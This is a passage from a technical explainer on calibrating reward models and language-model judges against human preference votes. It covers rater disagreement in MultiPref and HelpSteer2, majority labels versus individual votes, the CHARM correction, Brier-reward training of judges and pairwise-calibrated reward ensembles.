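In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained one language model with about 44,000 of the original comparisons and another with an equally large mixture of old and new ones. Crowdworkers preferred the second model. However, the new comparisons did not fully restore calibration, since the predicted Elo ratings were still too high for the final models.

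Calibration can also fail when the responses and the raters stay the same but the task changes. In experiments published in 2025, researchers changed the preferences raters reported by training the raters or rewording the question. Anthropic had a similar problem with an early version of its harmlessness task, which asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful response. This confused some workers, who often recorded the wrong choice.

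Calibration also depends on the choices people are offered. Anthropic's crowdworkers could say how strong their preference was, and the researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference. Suppose 45 of 100 people clearly prefer A, 15 clearly prefer B, and 40 mark the weakest preference, half of them for each response. A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons. On a website with two buttons that records every click, the same people would choose A 65% of the time, so a probability calibrated to Anthropic's data would be ten points too high for A.

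### Correcting scores for particular AI models

A reward model can also misjudge the responses of a particular AI model. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that five popular reward models gave some AI models much higher scores than was justified by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. One of the overrated models was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data.

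CHARM corrects the scores as follows.

1. Generate responses to 20,000 prompts with the overrated model and a reference model, and score them all with the reward model.
2. Calculate the overrated model's expected win rate from the two Elo ratings. A tie counts as half a win.
3. Find a constant Δ that brings the average predicted win rate to this figure when added to the overrated model's scores: average of σ(s(overrated) + Δ − s(reference)) = expected win rate.
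4. Label the response with the higher adjusted score as the winner of each pair, and train the reward model further on these labels.

For example, suppose the overrated model should win 40% of the time but the reward model predicts 78%. If the score difference is the same on every prompt, Δ is about −1.7.

This method calibrates by group, where each group is all comparisons between two AI models. It matches only the group's average, so the probabilities for individual prompts can still be wrong. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the prompts into six categories, the mismatch between predicted and expected win rates ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fitting a separate Δ for each category raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 71.4% to 72.3%. The target win rate may also be wrong for a category, since a model that wins 40% of all comparisons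 might win far more often in creative writing.

The fourth step discards the probabilities that the third step corrected. In the example, the adjusted difference is about −0.4 on every prompt, which corresponds to the correct win rate of 40%. But the overrated model now scores lower every time, so it loses every pair in the new training data. Real score differences vary, which makes the effect less extreme, but the share of wins in the labels still need not match the Arena.

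The extra training still helped most of the reward models. The table shows their accuracy on RM-Bench, along with that of a control that received the same extra training with uncorrected labels.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
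| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork had the largest mismatch and gained the most over its control. Mistral's whole gain seems to come from the extra training, because its control did equally well.

After correction, Skywork's predicted win rates were also closer to the Arena's, even for two AI models not used in the fitting. The correction probably extended to those two because it changed how the reward model scored style. In the uncorrected labels, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones, and in the corrected labels only 0.6 times as often. Correcting for a habit in one AI model can therefore also correct for it in others that share it, but predictions would now be worse for users who like emojis.

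## When raters disagree: the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 data

Several people often judge each pair in a preference dataset, but the published version may contain only the majority's choice. A reward model trained on such labels cannot learn which choices were unanimous and which were close. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and tested whether reward models can distinguish a close vote from a clear one.

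### How often raters disagreed, and why

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Raters in total | 189 | About 1,000 |
| Task | Compare two responses | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement between raters (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

MultiPref's raters could call a tie, or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a difference of one point between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. A pair has diverging preferences if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had a significant preference. Weighted kappa has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, but penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The standard release of HelpSteer2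 has only about 10,000 pairs because NVIDIA removed those with high disagreement.

Three of the researchers examined 50 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages below for the main causes can add up to more than 100.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
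| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Asking more raters would show how many people prefer each length, but not that one length is correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste or different readings of the request. With 50 pairs per dataset, the larger percentages have a standard error of about seven points, but errors in the responses clearly cause only a minority of disagreements in both datasets.

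### Similar confidence on close votes and clear ones

The researchers trained two Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B. One learned from majority labels and the other from every vote as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher in held-out pairs.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
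|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters disagreed strongly | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, neither model was noticeably less confident about contested pairs than about agreed ones, although at most three of the four raters can favour the same response when the pair is contested. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only three or four points lower for contested pairs. Both models were less confident about ties, so they detected when two responses were equally good, but not when raters were split between them.

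Training on all votes lowered confidence everywhere. This seems to have improved calibration on average, because Zhang and colleagues also report how often each model's preferred response matched an individual vote:

| Training labels | Average confidence | Match with individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 76.2% | 66.3% |
| MultiPref, all votes | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 72.5% | 68.3% |
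| HelpSteer2, all votes | 68.8% | 67.8% |

The models trained on majority labels were overconfident by about ten points on MultiPref and four on HelpSteer2, while those trained on all votes were off by no more than about one point. Errors at high and low confidence could still cancel out in these averages, but the close match suggests that the models trained on all votes mainly lack resolution. A model that gives 0.66 to both contested and agreed pairs can still match the average rate.

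Zhang and colleagues measured resolution with the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a Bradley–Terry model, the natural sign of divisiveness is a small gap between the two scores. Ranking pairs by this gap gave an AUROC of 0.458 on MultiPref with majority labels and 0.438 with all votes. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding values were 0.482 and 0.489. No calibration map can improve these values, because an increasing function of the gap leaves the pairs in the same order.

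Their alternative treats raters' rewards for each response as draws from a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. A difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counts as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. Suppose A's mean reward is one point higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters, 84% of them prefer A and almost none prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, 60% prefer A and 23% prefer B. A model that gives each response only a single score can't distinguish these two cases when the gap between the scores is the same.

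This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 more than the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, with almost identical accuracy. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the distribution of raters' scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, also 0.16 more than the better Bradley–Terry model. The gains are large partly because the baselines were worse than guessing. Skywork, an existing reward model that gives each response a single score, had an AUROC of 0.494 on MultiPref, and the gain over it is only 0.12. AUROC also depends only on the order of the pairs, so it does not test whether 23% of raters prefer B when the model predicts 23%.

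A language model acting as judge named a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs, about as often as in its agreed pairs (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of contested pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. When raters disagreed about a response that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A system that sends uncertain pairs to such a judge will usually get back a winner even when people disagree.

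### Majority labels or individual votes

The choice of labels matters for fitting a calibration map as well as for training. Suppose five raters judge every pair and always split 3 to 2 in favour of the response the model scores higher. The majority label then matches the model's preference every time, so a map fitted to majority labels outputs 100%. A map fitted to the individual votes would output 60%, which is how often a new rater will agree with the model.

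If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring A, a majority of five prefers A 68% of the time, and a majority of 51 does so 93% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority label and discards the individual votes, adding raters therefore makes the label a worse guide to how likely the next rater is to prefer A. Keeping only the cases on which all raters agree exaggerates probabilities in a similar way.

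*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three clusters of points. Raters agree about two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against individual votes from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the classifier more confident when it should have become less confident.

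They then compared calibration maps on four datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each photograph, and ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin conditions, and the researchers simulated nine raters per image for the first and five for the second. The table shows the top-class ECE in per cent for one network on each dataset. To calculate it, the researchers treated one randomly drawn vote per item as the correct label and averaged the ECE over 100 draws.

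| Map | Labels used for fitting | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI | ISIC 2019 | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.97 | 27.79 | 25.87 | 34.56 |
| Temperature scaling | Majority | 4.29 | 10.55 | 18.72 | 22.25 |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority | 4.46 | 11.55 | 20.03 | 23.02 |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51 | 3.22 | 9.76 | 5.13 |
| Temperature scaling | One vote per item | 1.45 | 2.82 | 10.09 | 5.07 |
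| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 1.25 | 2.57 | 8.35 | 3.94 |
| Temperature scaling | Softened majority | 1.57 | 4.16 | 9.34 | 5.05 |

Calibrating on majority labels still helped, because the networks were initially very overconfident, but it left most of the error on three of the four datasets. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible map that lets every class's score affect every other class, did worse than temperature scaling in seven of eight tests when both used majority labels. When Dirichlet calibration used all the votes, its ECE was 55% to 87% lower than that of temperature scaling on majority labels.

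Using one vote per item worked about as well as using all the votes. Temperature scaling fits a single number, and thousands of random votes determine it well even if each item has only one. But the votes must come from randomly chosen members of the pool. If one rater supplied them all, the calibration map would match that rater rather than the pool.

The method in the last row of the table uses no individual votes. Tao and colleagues estimated the average disagreement from the network's uncertainty. If the network assigned the majority label an average probability of 80%, they spread the remaining 20% evenly over all the classes. This worked well in most tests, but on ISIC 2019 with a different network it reduced the ECE only from 17.04% to 15.49%. A network's uncertainty may not match the raters' disagreement, so a developer would need at least some individual votes to check the result.

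Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found the same pattern in a subjective task, rating bullying comments on Instagram as mild, moderate or severe. Five people rated each of the 9,553 comments, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The squared error between the predicted and observed vote shares was 0.294 for a model trained on majority labels, 0.164 after fitting a map to majority labels, and 0.144 after fitting a map to the votes. Retraining the model on the votes and then calibrating it reduced the error only slightly further, to 0.137. Again, fitting the map to one vote per comment instead of five made almost no difference.

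None of these datasets compares AI responses, but the reasoning should also apply to a reward model's calibration map, which likewise has few parameters to fit. The ten points of overconfidence on MultiPref are consistent with this.

Individual votes are the wrong calibration target when a question has a right answer that raters sometimes miss. Suppose ten raters each independently have a 70% chance of being right, and seven choose A. A's vote share is 0.7, but if A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand, the probability that A is right is 0.97. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vote shares work as probabilities of being right on 39 datasets with known answers. The average ECE was 12%, and the vote shares were generally too low.

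*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate ECE against the right answers from unreliable labels. For example, if a rater says "yes" to 80% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and says "yes" to 45% of the statements in a bin, then half of the statements in that bin are true. On a question of taste, this correction would treat the minority's preference as a mistake. Errors in the responses contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the contested pairs examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so individual votes are the better target for most of these pairs, but not all.

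### Whether ECE makes sense without a right answer

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, object that the usual ECE is ill-defined when no label is correct. They imagine an ideal classifier that outputs the exact vote shares for every item. Its top class is always the majority's choice, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%. Its average confidence on part of ChaosNLI is only 75%, so its ECE there is 0.25. That is worse than the ECE of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, which was 0.14 before temperature scaling and 0.03 after.

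Tao and colleagues reply by scoring against a randomly chosen rater's vote. Whether that rater prefers response A has a definite outcome even if neither response is objectively better, so the probability assigned to it can be right or wrong. The ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated on this measure. Anthropic's 2022 test also checked predictions against individual crowdworkers' choices.

Baan and colleagues prefer to compare the forecast with the whole distribution of votes for each item:

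distance = ½ Σ |predicted probability of class k − share of raters who chose k|

On this measure, temperature scaling improved RoBERTa's score only from 0.26 to 0.22. Most of the apparent improvement in ECE came from matching averages, and the forecasts for individual items remained far from the votes.

ECE against random votes and distance from the vote shares measure different things. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A in half of all pairs and 30% do in the other half, and a model always gives A a probability of 0.6. Its ECE is zero, so it is calibrated in the sense used in the earlier sections, but its prediction is 0.3 away from the vote share on every pair. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses a measure between the two. It sorts items into bins by the predicted probability of each class and compares the average prediction with the average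 vote share in each bin. This is class-wise ECE with vote shares in place of labels, and the model in the example would also get a perfect score on it.

The distance needs many votes per item. With four votes per pair, as in MultiPref, a perfect forecast of 0.6 would differ from the observed vote share by 0.21 on average, by chance alone. With one vote per pair, the distance becomes the absolute error, which rewards false certainty. Squared error doesn't reward false certainty, but it still can't reach zero with a small sample. Bisharat and colleagues estimated by simulation that even a perfect forecast would score 0.069 on their data, so their best result of 0.137 is only 0.068 above the estimated minimum.

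### When the pool of raters changes

Calibration against random votes depends on the pool the raters come from. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language models to predict preferences, defines the true preference probability as the average of the raters' own probabilities over that pool. With two groups, this is

P(A preferred) = w × P(first group prefers A) + (1 − w) × P(second group prefers A)

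where w is the first group's share of the pool. Since length was the most common cause of disagreement, suppose one group likes detail and the other likes brevity. A is a long response that detail lovers prefer 90% of the time and brevity lovers prefer 40% of the time. If 70% of the raters like detail, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75% of votes. If only 30% like detail, A wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. A model that was perfectly calibrated for the original pool is now 20 points too high, although no individual has changed their mind.

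If every pair with a probability of 0.75 behaved like this, the developer could collect votes from the new pool and fit a map that turns 0.75 into 0.55. But the groups may differ in other ways on other pairs:

| Pair | Detail lovers prefer A | Brevity lovers prefer A | Votes for A, old pool | Votes for A, new pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Same length, A is clearer | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
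| A is shorter | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

Because the model gives A the same probability in all three cases, a map that uses only this probability must also give them the same corrected value. If the three kinds of pair are equally common, the best value is about 0.72. This makes the model calibrated again on average, but the corrected value is 17 percentage points too high when A is longer and 15 too low when A is shorter. More votes from the new pool would make the 0.72 estimate more certain without reducing these errors.

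In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, which gives two real pools of raters. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. Yet both pools ranked the dataset's six AI models in the same order, and switching pools changed each model's win rate by less than three percentage points. As in the example, large changes on individual pairs nearly cancelled out in the average.

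Some of these reversals would happen even if experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes. If every rater had an 80% chance of choosing A, two groups of two raters would choose opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each group was unanimous. The two experts gave different labels to half of all pairs, so chance could explain much of the 9.2%. Jha also found that three language-model judges matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may reflect a real difference between the pools, or only that the experts' labels are harder to predict.

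A map can correct for a new pool if it also uses the features of a pair that divide the raters. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models acting as judges, which requires predictions to match human preference rates at every confidence level within chosen groups of pairs. If the groups were "A is longer", "same length" and "A is shorter", a map fitted to votes from the new pool could return 0.55, 0.75 and 0.87. But the developer has to identify the relevant features in advance and needs enough new votes for each group.

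Another approach estimates each group's preferences separately and combines them in the new proportions, which requires knowing who cast each vote. Demographic details may be a poor substitute for rater identities. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained differences in how raters used the scoring scale. After correction for multiple tests, only one link remained, between gender and how high a rater's scores were overall, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. So two pools with the same demographic mix could still need different calibration maps.

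## Predicting the share of raters who prefer a response

A calibration map fitted to individual votes corrects a model's probabilities after training. A developer can also train the model to predict the vote share. If 70% of a rater pool prefer response A to response B, the model should output 0.7 for that pair.

*Judging with Confidence* predicts this share with a language model acting as a judge. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, can reason about them in writing, and then writes the probability that A is better. The researchers trained judges in two ways. When a pair had ten votes, they averaged the votes and taught the judge to write the average by imitating example outputs. When a pair had only one vote, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule.

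### Why single votes are enough

Each vote is 0 or 1, so it may seem that training on single votes must push the judge towards 0 or 1. The Brier reward avoids this. If the judge writes q, and y is 1 when the rater prefers A and 0 otherwise, the reward is 1 − (q − y)², or one minus the Brier score. If a share p of raters prefer A, the expected reward is therefore

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. With p = 0.7, the judge gets an average reward of 0.79 for writing 0.7, 0.75 for writing 0.5, and 0.70 for writing 1. With a simpler reward of 1 for naming the rater's choice, the judge would learn to name A every time.

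If the judge's number varies between runs, the expected reward falls by the variance of that number. A judge that alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 averages 0.7, but its expected reward is only 0.75. Output without a readable number gets no reward, so the judge also learns to follow the format.

The researchers also tried a logarithmic reward, the log of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. The true share maximises this reward too, but the penalties for confident mistakes are much larger. Predicting 0.99 for A when the rater prefers B gives a reward of 0.02 under the Brier rule and −4.6 under the logarithmic one. To keep the penalties finite, the researchers raised probabilities below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowered those above 0.999 to 0.999.

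The proof covers the expected reward, but the training algorithm can change what the judge learns. GRPO, the algorithm used here, samples several outputs for each pair and compares their rewards. Suppose the true share is 0.7, and half of the sampled outputs are 0.75 and half are 0.65. An output of 0.75 earns 0.06 more than 0.65 when the vote is for A, and 0.14 less when it is for B. Votes for A are common enough that the two effects cancel on average (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14). But the original version of GRPO also divides the reward gaps by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the two gaps equal. Then 70% of the updates push the judge's output up and 30% push it down with the same force, so it drifts towards 1.

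The researchers cite the original algorithm and do not mention removing this step. In the paper's four worked examples from the main dataset, the vote shares were 100%, 90%, 70% and 50%, and the judges trained with the Brier reward predicted 99%, 98%, 99% and 75% respectively. Three of the four predictions are too high, which is consistent with the drift, but four examples are weak evidence.

### Results on Gemma and Qwen

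The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested them on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The table compares the trained judges with untrained ones. "Letter probabilities" are the probabilities that an untrained judge assigns to the answers "A" and "B", and temperature scaling adjusts these with one fitted number. Lower values are better in every column.

| Judge | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: ECE | Gemma: Brier score | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: ECE | Qwen: Brier score |
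|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons and writes a number | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 0.1445 | 0.1571 | 0.1693 | 0.1965 |
| Letter probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 0.1416 | 0.1775 | 0.2102 | 0.2133 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 0.1224 | 0.1173 | 0.1529 | 0.1646 |
| Imitation of averaged votes | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 0.1257 | 0.1143 | 0.1341 | 0.1394 |
| Imitation, with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 0.1332 | 0.1033 | 0.1095 | 0.1324 |
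| Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 0.0946 | 0.0893 | 0.1015 | 0.1103 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 0.1173 | 0.1192 | 0.1472 | 0.1474 |

The squared error compares the prediction with the share of the ten votes that favoured the response. The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error and Brier score on both models. The logarithmic reward did worse throughout, which the researchers attribute to instability caused by its heavy penalties.

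Temperature scaling did well for a method that takes so little compute. Starting from the letter probabilities, it reduced squared error 81% as much as the Brier reward did on Gemma and 68% as much on Qwen. On Gemma, it also had a lower squared error than both kinds of imitation and the logarithmic reward.

Asking an untrained judge the same question many times worked less well. The share of 30 sampled verdicts that favoured a response had a squared error of 0.1217 on Gemma, hardly better than the 0.1248 from ten verdicts. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model's verdicts differ, but that rate need not match how often raters disagree.

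Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses, which should not affect the probability that A is better. Untrained Qwen, asked for a number without reasoning, picked the same winner in both orders only 49.6% of the time. After training with the Brier reward, it did so 90.1% of the time.

### What ECE misses

ECE alone does not show the benefit of training Gemma with the Brier reward. The trained judge's squared error is 9% lower than that of temperature scaling, and its Brier score is 23% lower. It also agreed with the majority on 87.1% of pairs, compared with 80.7% for temperature scaling. But its ECE is 0.0879, higher than that of temperature scaling (0.0827) and the untrained judge that reasons before writing a number (0.0869).

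A judge can have a lower ECE than another but a worse Brier score. For example, one judge might pick the majority's choice in 80% of pairs and always give its pick a probability of 0.8, while a second picks the majority's choice in 90% of pairs and always gives its pick 0.95. The first has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The second has an ECE of 0.05 but a Brier score of 0.0925, which is better because lower scores are better. ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, whereas the Brier score also improves when a judge is right more often.

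On Qwen, the Brier reward also had the lower ECE, 0.1015 against 0.1529 for temperature scaling. The method with the lower ECE therefore depends on the base model, while the Brier reward does better on the other two measures with both models.

The ECE and Brier score in this comparison also have the wrong target for a judge meant to predict vote shares, because the researchers calculated both against the majority's choice, leaving out ties. Baan and colleagues' objection therefore applies. A judge that predicted every vote share perfectly would look miscalibrated, while one that always gave the majority's choice a probability of 1 would score zero, the best possible score, on both. Only the squared error in the table measures how well the judge predicts vote shares.

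*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) examines language models that label data. It names the target of every ECE figure and reports agreement with an individual human separately from agreement with the human majority. The target also affects how much correction a model seems to need. For one network that classifies photographs, Tao and colleagues found a best temperature of 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares.

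### One vote on many prompts

Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each, and imitation used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, so both had the same number of votes. On both models, reinforcement learning with the Brier reward did better than imitation on every measure in the table.

This comparison changes the training method as well as the data. To separate the two, the researchers also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes. This judge did better than the untrained one but worse than the judge trained on 50,000 prompts, which suggests that the variety of prompts matters. But if both runs made one pass through their data, the larger set also meant ten times as much training.

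There is a statistical reason to expect the same result. Suppose the judge needs to learn the average vote share for some kind of pair, such as a long response against a short one. If the developer collects m votes on each of n pairs, the variance of the estimated average is

(variance of the share between pairs) / n + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nm)

The budget fixes the total number of votes, nm, so the second term stays the same however the developer spreads the votes. The first term shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Suppose the shares average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 votes, the typical error is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 pairs with one vote each, and 2.4 points for 100 pairs with ten votes each.

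Comparing predictions with the vote shares of individual pairs still takes several votes per pair, so the researchers collected ten for each test pair.

### Simulated raters and human ones

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, supplied about 110,000 of these votes while playing randomly chosen personas, and none came from people. The "everyday user" persona had a 40% chance of being chosen, and six others had 10% each, including a safety advocate, an arts critic and a "concision champion". Gemini had to choose A or B every time.

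The simulation made it affordable to collect ten votes per test pair and let the researchers draw raters at random, as the theory requires. But the training and test votes came from the same seven personas in the same proportions, so the results do not show what happens when the raters change. The judge also learned how often Gemini's verdict varies with the persona and from run to run, which may differ from how often people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models asked to adopt a viewpoint are often inconsistent or rely on stereotypes.

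The researchers also tested their judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that three human experts had judged. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the experts' majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for the older model GPT-4. This is evidence that what the judge learned from Gemini helps it predict human choices. The results don't show whether its probabilities are calibrated, because the researchers report only agreement, precision, recall and F1 score. They could have tested calibration by comparing the judge's probabilities with the individual experts' votes.

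A test on Chatbot Arena data comes closer. The researchers used the judges to predict how often people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 on 900 prompts. The human win rate was 43.4%, but one untrained judge predicted 74.0%. The trained judges did better, but even the closest prediction from any judge, 36.6%, was about seven percentage points too low. With 900 votes, the standard error of the human win rate is less than two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Since a win rate is an average, the errors on individual prompts could be much larger.

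In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) left the language model unchanged and used ratings from real people to train a small add-on that adjusts the model's internal calculations at one layer. For ratings on an ordered scale, they used the ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule that penalises predictions more the further they are from the actual rating. If a rater gives a response 5 out of 5, the rule penalises a prediction of 4 less than a prediction of 1.

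The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions and the distribution of human ratings. This distance is zero for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that do not overlap.

| Method | Average of 14 benchmarks | HelpSteer2, helpfulness | HelpSteer3, code preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 | 0.542 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.608 |
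| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.448 | 0.576 |
| Trained add-on | 0.352 | 0.432 | 0.546 |

Training on individual human ratings works, but a flexible calibration map achieved 88% of the average improvement without changing the model's internals. The add-on's advantage over that map was 0.025 on average, 0.016 on HelpSteer2 and 0.030 on HelpSteer3. Retraining the model itself reduced the average distance slightly further, to 0.338. In preliminary experiments, an add-on trained on one benchmark had limited use on others, so a developer would probably need new ratings for each task.

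### An ensemble that votes like the raters

The judge outputs a vote share without modelling individual voters. Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward functions, each of which scores one response in every pair higher than the other, and use the share of functions that score A higher as the predicted vote share. If seven of ten functions score A higher, the prediction is 70%. The functions can also have unequal weights.

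An ensemble of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, it correctly predicts the share of raters who prefer one response to the other. Its error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares. Pairwise calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only requires predictions to match the shares on average.

Using several functions lets a developer train a separate language model on each. A system could then show users a range of answers, let them choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random with probability proportional to its weight.

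A small ensemble can be reasonably accurate. Suppose each rater's preferences follow some fixed reward function. Pick k raters at random and give each of their functions a weight of 1/k. If a share p of all raters prefer A on some pair, the number among the k who prefer A follows a binomial distribution with mean kp and variance kp(1 − p). Dividing by k gives the predicted share, which is right on average and has an expected squared error of

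kp(1 − p) / k² = p(1 − p) / k ≤ 1 / (4k)

The inequality holds because p(1 − p) is never larger than 1/4, its value when raters are evenly split. The limit applies to every pair, so it also applies to the average over pairs. If randomly chosen groups of k raters have an average error of at most 1/(4k), at least one group must have an error no larger than that.

| Reward functions (k) | Largest expected squared error | As a typical error in the vote share |
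|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50 points |
| 5 | 0.05 | 22 points |
| 25 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 5 points |

With five functions, the expected squared error is at most 0.05. When raters split 80 to 20 on a pair of responses, it is 0.16/5 = 0.032, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points. The limit does not depend on the number of raters in the population. Halving the typical error requires four times as many functions.

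By the same formula, five new votes per pair from Gemini's personas would predict the vote share at least as well as the judge trained with the Brier reward, although the judge needs no new votes. The judge's squared error on Gemma was 0.0764, measured against ten votes per pair. Chance variation in those ten votes accounts for at most 1/40, or 0.025, so the judge's squared error against the true vote share is at least 0.051. The expected squared error of five new votes is at most 0.05. Baan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 20 human votes per item and found that the language model RoBERTa had many more large errors than the small human sample.

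### Building the ensemble

The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but not how to find it. Developers see only a few votes from each rater, not the rater's whole reward function. Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even when there is only one prompt and the vote share for every pair of responses is known.

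They therefore build the ensemble one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the vote shares, using squared error.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share.
3. Train another reward model to fit these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the ensemble and refit all the weights.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and the first model also prefers A. The ensemble predicts 100%, which leaves an error of −0.3, so the next model learns to prefer B. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then give the correct share. The method can fail on pairs where all raters agree. If the first model is right about such a pair, no error remains to train the next model to match the raters. If the next model prefers the other response, the ensemble predicts disagreement where there is none.

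Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. They compared each ensemble with the best possible single function, which always prefers the majority's choice. If the majority's share is m, this function's squared error is (1 − m)². Ensembles of two to four models had lower errors than this on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at about six models.

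This is a low bar on some of the datasets, because a single function can predict only 0% or 100%. A forecast of 50% on every pair has a squared error of (m − 0.5)², which is lower than (1 − m)² by exactly 0.75 − m. The average majority share is therefore enough to compare the two:

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of always predicting 50%, compared with the best single function |
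|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
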